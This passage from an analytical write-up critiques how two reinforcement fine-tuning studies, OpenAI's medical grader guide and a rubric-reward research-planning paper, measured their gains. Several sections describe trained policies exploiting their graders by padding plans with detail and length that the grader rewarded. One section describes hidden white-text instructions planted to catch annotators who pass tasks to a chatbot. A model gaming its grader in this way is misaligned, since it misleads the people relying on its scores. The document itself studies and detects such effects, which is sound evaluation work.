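| o3, a larger model | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 |

The gain is 5.3 points, or 8% of the starting score. OpenAI calls it a gain in accuracy, but the scores are averages of partial credit, so the gain doesn't mean that five more answers were right.

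The baseline is sound in most respects. Both versions of o4-mini got the same prompt, reasoning setting and number of runs. OpenAI also tried other prompts on the base model and found no meaningful improvement. However, the trained model used an average of 1,820 reasoning tokens per question, compared with 424 before training. Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning, which a user could perhaps get from the untrained model by choosing a higher reasoning setting. Running the untrained model at that setting would have tested this.

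### How much of the five points could be chance

Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gain, because the trained model's worst run beat the base model's best. If training had made no difference, all three of the trained model's runs would beat all three of the base model's only one time in 20. But all six runs used the same 100 questions, so this comparison can't show whether the gain would appear on other questions.

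The 95% interval for the gain on new questions depends on how much scores vary between questions, which the guide doesn't report for Model Grader 2. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.67 can't have a standard deviation above 0.47, and 0.35 is a plausible value. With a standard deviation of 0.35, treating the two models' scores as separate samples gives an interval of −4 to 15 points.

Pairing the two models' scores by question would narrow the interval, but the amount depends on how correlated the scores are, which can't be determined from the averages. The interval is 1 to 10 points if the correlation is 0.8, and −2 to 12 if it is 0.5. The gain is statistically significant only if the correlation is above about 0.7, which is plausible for a model and its own fine-tuned version.

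Readers would need the 600 individual scores (100 questions, two models, three runs each) to calculate a paired interval. OpenAI's code saves those scores to files, but the guide includes only their averages.

### Test questions that were also validation questions

The code shows that OpenAI gave the training service the 100 test questions as its validation file. The service therefore scored the policy on them repeatedly during training, and the guide plots test scores for all three graders. The policy did not train on these questions, but the people designing the graders could see its scores on them.

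The harm is probably modest, because OpenAI changed Model Grader 1 in response to visibly bad answers, not to gain another point on the test. Even so, the final score comes from at least the third training run, on questions the team had watched throughout. The source had thousands of unused questions, so OpenAI could easily have drawn a fresh 100 for the final test.

### A second grader hidden in the printed output

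The guide reports no score from an independent grader. OpenAI used o3 to check whether its graders ranked answers sensibly, and says real projects need experts for this. But the printed output happens to include a second assessment.

After the final scores, OpenAI lists some of the trained model's mistakes and attributes them to harsh grading by Model Grader 2. One score in that list is 0.5037037, so the scores can't come from Model Grader 2, which rounds to three decimal places. They fit the original text-matching program. For example, the long answer about rheumatic fever gets exactly 0.85, the score the program gives an answer that contains every word of the reference but doesn't match it exactly.

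The chart of score distributions appears to use the same numbers. If so, exact matches fell from 24 before training to 20 after, and the average text-matching score fell by about three points. These numbers don't support OpenAI's interpretation of the chart as a sign of "stronger medical reasoning".

They don't show that the model got worse at medicine either. The program gives little credit for a correct synonym, and an answer with one extra word no longer counts as an exact match. It scored "carotid duplex ultrasound" at only 0.55 against the reference "carotid doppler", though the two terms describe much the same examination.

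A doctor could settle the matter in less than three and a half hours by blind-grading one run from each model, a total of 200 short answers, at a minute each. The doctor should also check the reference answers, which OpenAI accepted without checking. OpenAI suspected that some were wrong, because o3 and the trained model sometimes both scored zero on the same question.

### Training a model to write research plans

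Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to turn a research goal into a plan. One goal was to find an automated way to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools.

Models wrote almost all the material. Llama 4 Maverick read published papers and extracted goals, each with 15 rubric items and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each rubric to 10 items and picked the best goal from each paper. The machine-learning set has 6,872 training goals and 685 test goals, each from a different paper. The test goals come from papers selected for special presentation at two leading conferences, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025.

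The policy was Qwen3-30B, and the training grader was a frozen copy of it. The grader can usefully grade the policy's plans because it gets the rubric and the reference solution, while the policy gets only the goal. A plan passes a rubric item only if it meets the item and the relevant part of the plan satisfies seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and avoiding unnecessary cost. The reward is the share of items passed.

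In early experiments, the plans grew much longer. A long plan is more likely to touch on every item, and language model graders tend to favor length. Goel and colleagues therefore limited the final plan to 750 words and subtracted a full point from the reward if the plan ran over or lacked the required tags. The untrained model already met these rules more than 99% of the time, so learning the format can't explain the gain.

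### What the ablations show

An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Goel and colleagues ran their ablations on a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, and had Claude Sonnet 4 score the plans on validation questions.

| Version | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| Before training | 12.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Full method | 29.7% |
| Full method with a KL penalty | 23.3% |
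| Without the rubric for each goal | 20.9% |
| Without the general guidelines | 19.8% |
| Without the filtering of training data | 28.8% |

The two rows without a rubric or without guidelines need careful interpretation because the test uses both, so a policy trained on only one will naturally do worse. Goel and colleagues recognized this and had judges compare whole plans instead. The judges preferred the full method in 63% of comparisons with the guidelines-only version and 69% with the rubric-only version. On feasibility, they preferred it in only 16% and 29%, respectively.

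Removing the KL penalty raised the score by 6.4 points, but it also removed a restraint on exploiting the grader. The researchers checked for exploitation by reading some of the plans. All these scores are probably a little high, because the researchers chose each version's checkpoint by its score on the same validation set.

### Gains under a jury of other models

For the main results, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 applied the rubrics to the test plans. Goel and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three fields and report relative gains of 12% to 22%. The table gives the average scores from these three judges, then how often each judge preferred the trained model's plan when comparing two whole plans.

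| Field | Items satisfied | Relative gain | GPT-5 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6% → 31.4% | 22.6% | 62% | 80% | 52% |
| Recent preprints in eight subjects | 27.3% → 30.6% | 11.8% | 56% | 65% | 29% |
| Medicine | 39.6% → 45.0% | 13.6% | 61% | 69% | 29% |

The gains are 5.8, 3.2 and 5.4 percentage points. They are unlikely to come from the choice of test questions. In machine learning, for example, each judge's score has a margin of error of about half a point, so a 5.8-point gain is far larger than chance would produce. The paper reports only one trained model per field, so it is unknown whether a second training run would do as well.

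Claude is not an independent grader by the definition used here. It had filtered the rubrics, and the researchers used its validation scores to stop training at step 100, which gave it a part in choosing the model. Using a second grader this way was sensible, because after about step 120 the training grader's score kept rising while Claude's stopped keeping pace, and the plans were filling up with superfluous detail. In machine learning, the scores Claude gave rose by 7.0 points, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5 and 5.3 for Gemini. Leaving Claude out reduces the relative gain from 22.6% to 19.4%.

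The preferences raise a further doubt about the other two fields, preprints and medicine. With the rubric, Claude gave the trained models higher scores in both, but when it compared whole plans, it preferred the untrained model about 71% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in medical answers, and it can mean the rubrics leave out something important. The other two judges still preferred the trained models, and no experts assessed plans in these fields.

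The model trained on medical papers also did better on preprints than the one trained on preprints. It had evidently learned something general rather than facts about one field. That could be good planning or a style that rubric graders reward in any field.

### The expert study

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners. Three experts assessed two plans for each of 100 test goals, with 45 minutes per assessment, or 225 hours in total. They saw the plans labelled only as A and B, and they gave their preferences before seeing the rubric. This order let them mark down faults that no rubric item mentions. The researchers ran the study once, after choosing the final model.

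The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of assessments, plus or minus 5.3 points. Average ratings rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The trained plans won on meeting the requirements (77.1%), predicted outcomes (73.4%) and soundness (72.5%), but lost on clarity (43.7%) and feasibility (36.4%).

The loss on feasibility matches a weakness in the training grader, which was a frozen copy of the policy. During training, the grader rated the plans increasingly well on cost and effort, while Claude rated them increasingly poorly. The policy had learned to write more elaborate plans, and the grader did not penalize the added complexity.

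When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times and the untrained one twice. A 70% preference would produce about the same split if the three votes were independent, with about 34 of 100 goals unanimous for the trained model and three for the untrained one. The unanimous votes are therefore not evidence of a preference stronger than 70%. The experts favored the trained model overall but hardly agreed about which particular plans were better.

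The researchers also guarded against experts handing the work to a chatbot, after catching one annotator doing so in a pilot. They hid instructions in white text, such as a phrase to include, that would show up if someone pasted the task into a language model. The task instructions also give a volume of 500 samples, while the results cover 100. Explaining when and why the number changed would help readers rule out selection.

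### Why the jury and the experts agree so weakly

The jury's majority preference matched the experts' majority on 69.2% of goals. Both groups usually favored the trained model, so they would have matched on about 56% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.297 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. With 100 goals, the true kappa could be from about 0.1 to 0.5.

A judge that always picked the trained model would probably have had higher raw agreement with the experts than the jury did. If the experts' votes were independent, their majority would favor the trained model on about 78% of goals. The jury is therefore a poor guide to which plan is better for a given goal. Its average can still be informative if its errors don't favor either model, and in machine learning the experts confirmed the direction of the jury's result. Agreement varied between judges,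 from a kappa of 0.44 for GPT-5 to 0.08 for Claude, so Claude's dissent on medicine and preprints is weak evidence too.

The experts and the jury of models differed most in strictness. The experts had instructions to fail an item if the plan had any relevant weakness, but they passed items that the plan addressed imperfectly. They passed 73.8% of items before training and 79.8% after, while the jury passed about a quarter before and a third after. The models nearly always failed the items that the experts failed, but they passed only 22% to 49% of the items that the experts passed.

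Leniency toward both plans makes the ratings near 8, which the scale defines as a clear plan with only minor mistakes, less reassuring, but it doesn't undermine the preference for the trained plan. Correcting the jury's scores with the experts' grades would require separate error rates for each model. GPT-5 passed 22% of the items that experts passed in the untrained plans and 29% in the trained ones, while Gemini's share fell from 49% to 46%.

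The experts judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. That is reassuring about the items Llama wrote, but it doesn't show whether any are missing. Rubrics extracted from a published paper may also favor that paper's solution. For example, the rubric for the tool-instructions goal requires a trial-and-error method, although the goal itself doesn't.

### From a preferred plan to finished research

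No one carried out the plans. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that expert preference is a reasonable substitute when a person will revise the plan first. But the experts could only predict how the plans would turn out, and predictions about research ideas can be wrong.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterward. Scores for the language model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a later paper that analyzes the study, the overall score fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and 0.63 for the experts'. On expected effectiveness, the model's ideas scored 6.00 before execution, compared with 4.83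 for the experts'. Afterward they scored 4.13, compared with 4.78, although that final difference was not statistically significant.

The trained model might still keep its advantage if the plans were carried out. The earlier study compared a model with people, while Goel and colleagues compared two versions of one model, and both versions' scores might fall by the same amount. The low feasibility ratings are a reason to check. A team could pick 20 goals, have researchers carry out both plans for each, and ask reviewers to score the results without knowing which plan produced them. With 20 pairs, the team could detect only a large difference, but it would also learn which steps fail in practice.

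### The two reports side by side

| Check | OpenAI's medical guide | Goel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the test | Reported: 100 random questions from a public set, reference answers unchecked | Reported: 685 machine-learning goals from papers not used in training, with goals and rubrics written by models |
| Baseline | Mostly passed: same prompt and settings, but the trained model reasons four times as long | Passed: same task and length limit, and the base model already followed the format |
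| Chance in the questions | Not settled: no question-level scores | Passed: the gain is many times the margin of error |
| Repeated training | Not reported | Not reported: one trained model per field |
| Selection | Failed: the test questions were also the validation questions | Mostly passed: separate validation set, but one judge also chose the checkpoint |
| Grader overfitting | Failed: only the training grader scored the final test | Partly passed: a second grader caught it and training stopped earlier, but plans became less feasible |
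| Independent grading | Not reported | Passed in machine learning, with blind experts; models only in other fields |
| Results in real use | Not reported | Not tested, as the paper acknowledges |

OpenAI's result is best read as showing that training raised scores from Model Grader 2 by about five points on these 100 questions. Goel and colleagues have good evidence that machine-learning experts prefer their model's plans. Their evidence for medicine and other subjects is weaker, and neither report shows how well the trained model's output works in practice.

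### The minimum a report should state

Most of the gaps in that table would take little work to fill. OpenAI already had the 600 scores, and Goel and colleagues could have shown the jury's average with and without the judge that chose the checkpoint. A report on a small benchmark needs at least six entries, filled in here for the contract model with results from earlier in the example.

| What to state | The contract team's entry |
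|---|---|
| Size and origin of the test | 60 questions written by the team, about contracts that appear nowhere in training |
| Baseline setup | 33 of 60 correct, with the same prompt, length limit and number of attempts for both models |
| Question-level results | 15 answers improved, 6 got worse and 39 kept the same grade; a file contains every answer and grade |
| Runs and choices | One training run and ten checkpoints; the best scored 42 and the average was 38 |
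| Training and evaluation graders | The same language model, with the same instructions, scored both training and the test |
| Independent score | Lawyers grading blind passed 31 answers before training and 36 after; the gain is 8 points, with a 95% interval of −6 to 23 |

If a team has no independent score, it should say so in that row. It should also give the full grading prompt and the version of every model, because a grader can behave differently after an update.

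The file of answers is the most useful entry. A reader can use it to recalculate the interval, look for padding, or hire another lawyer to grade the same 120 answers. If the contracts are confidential, the team can publish the grades without the text, which still allows a paired comparison. A team that wants to reuse the questions can give the answers to an outside evaluator instead of publishing them.
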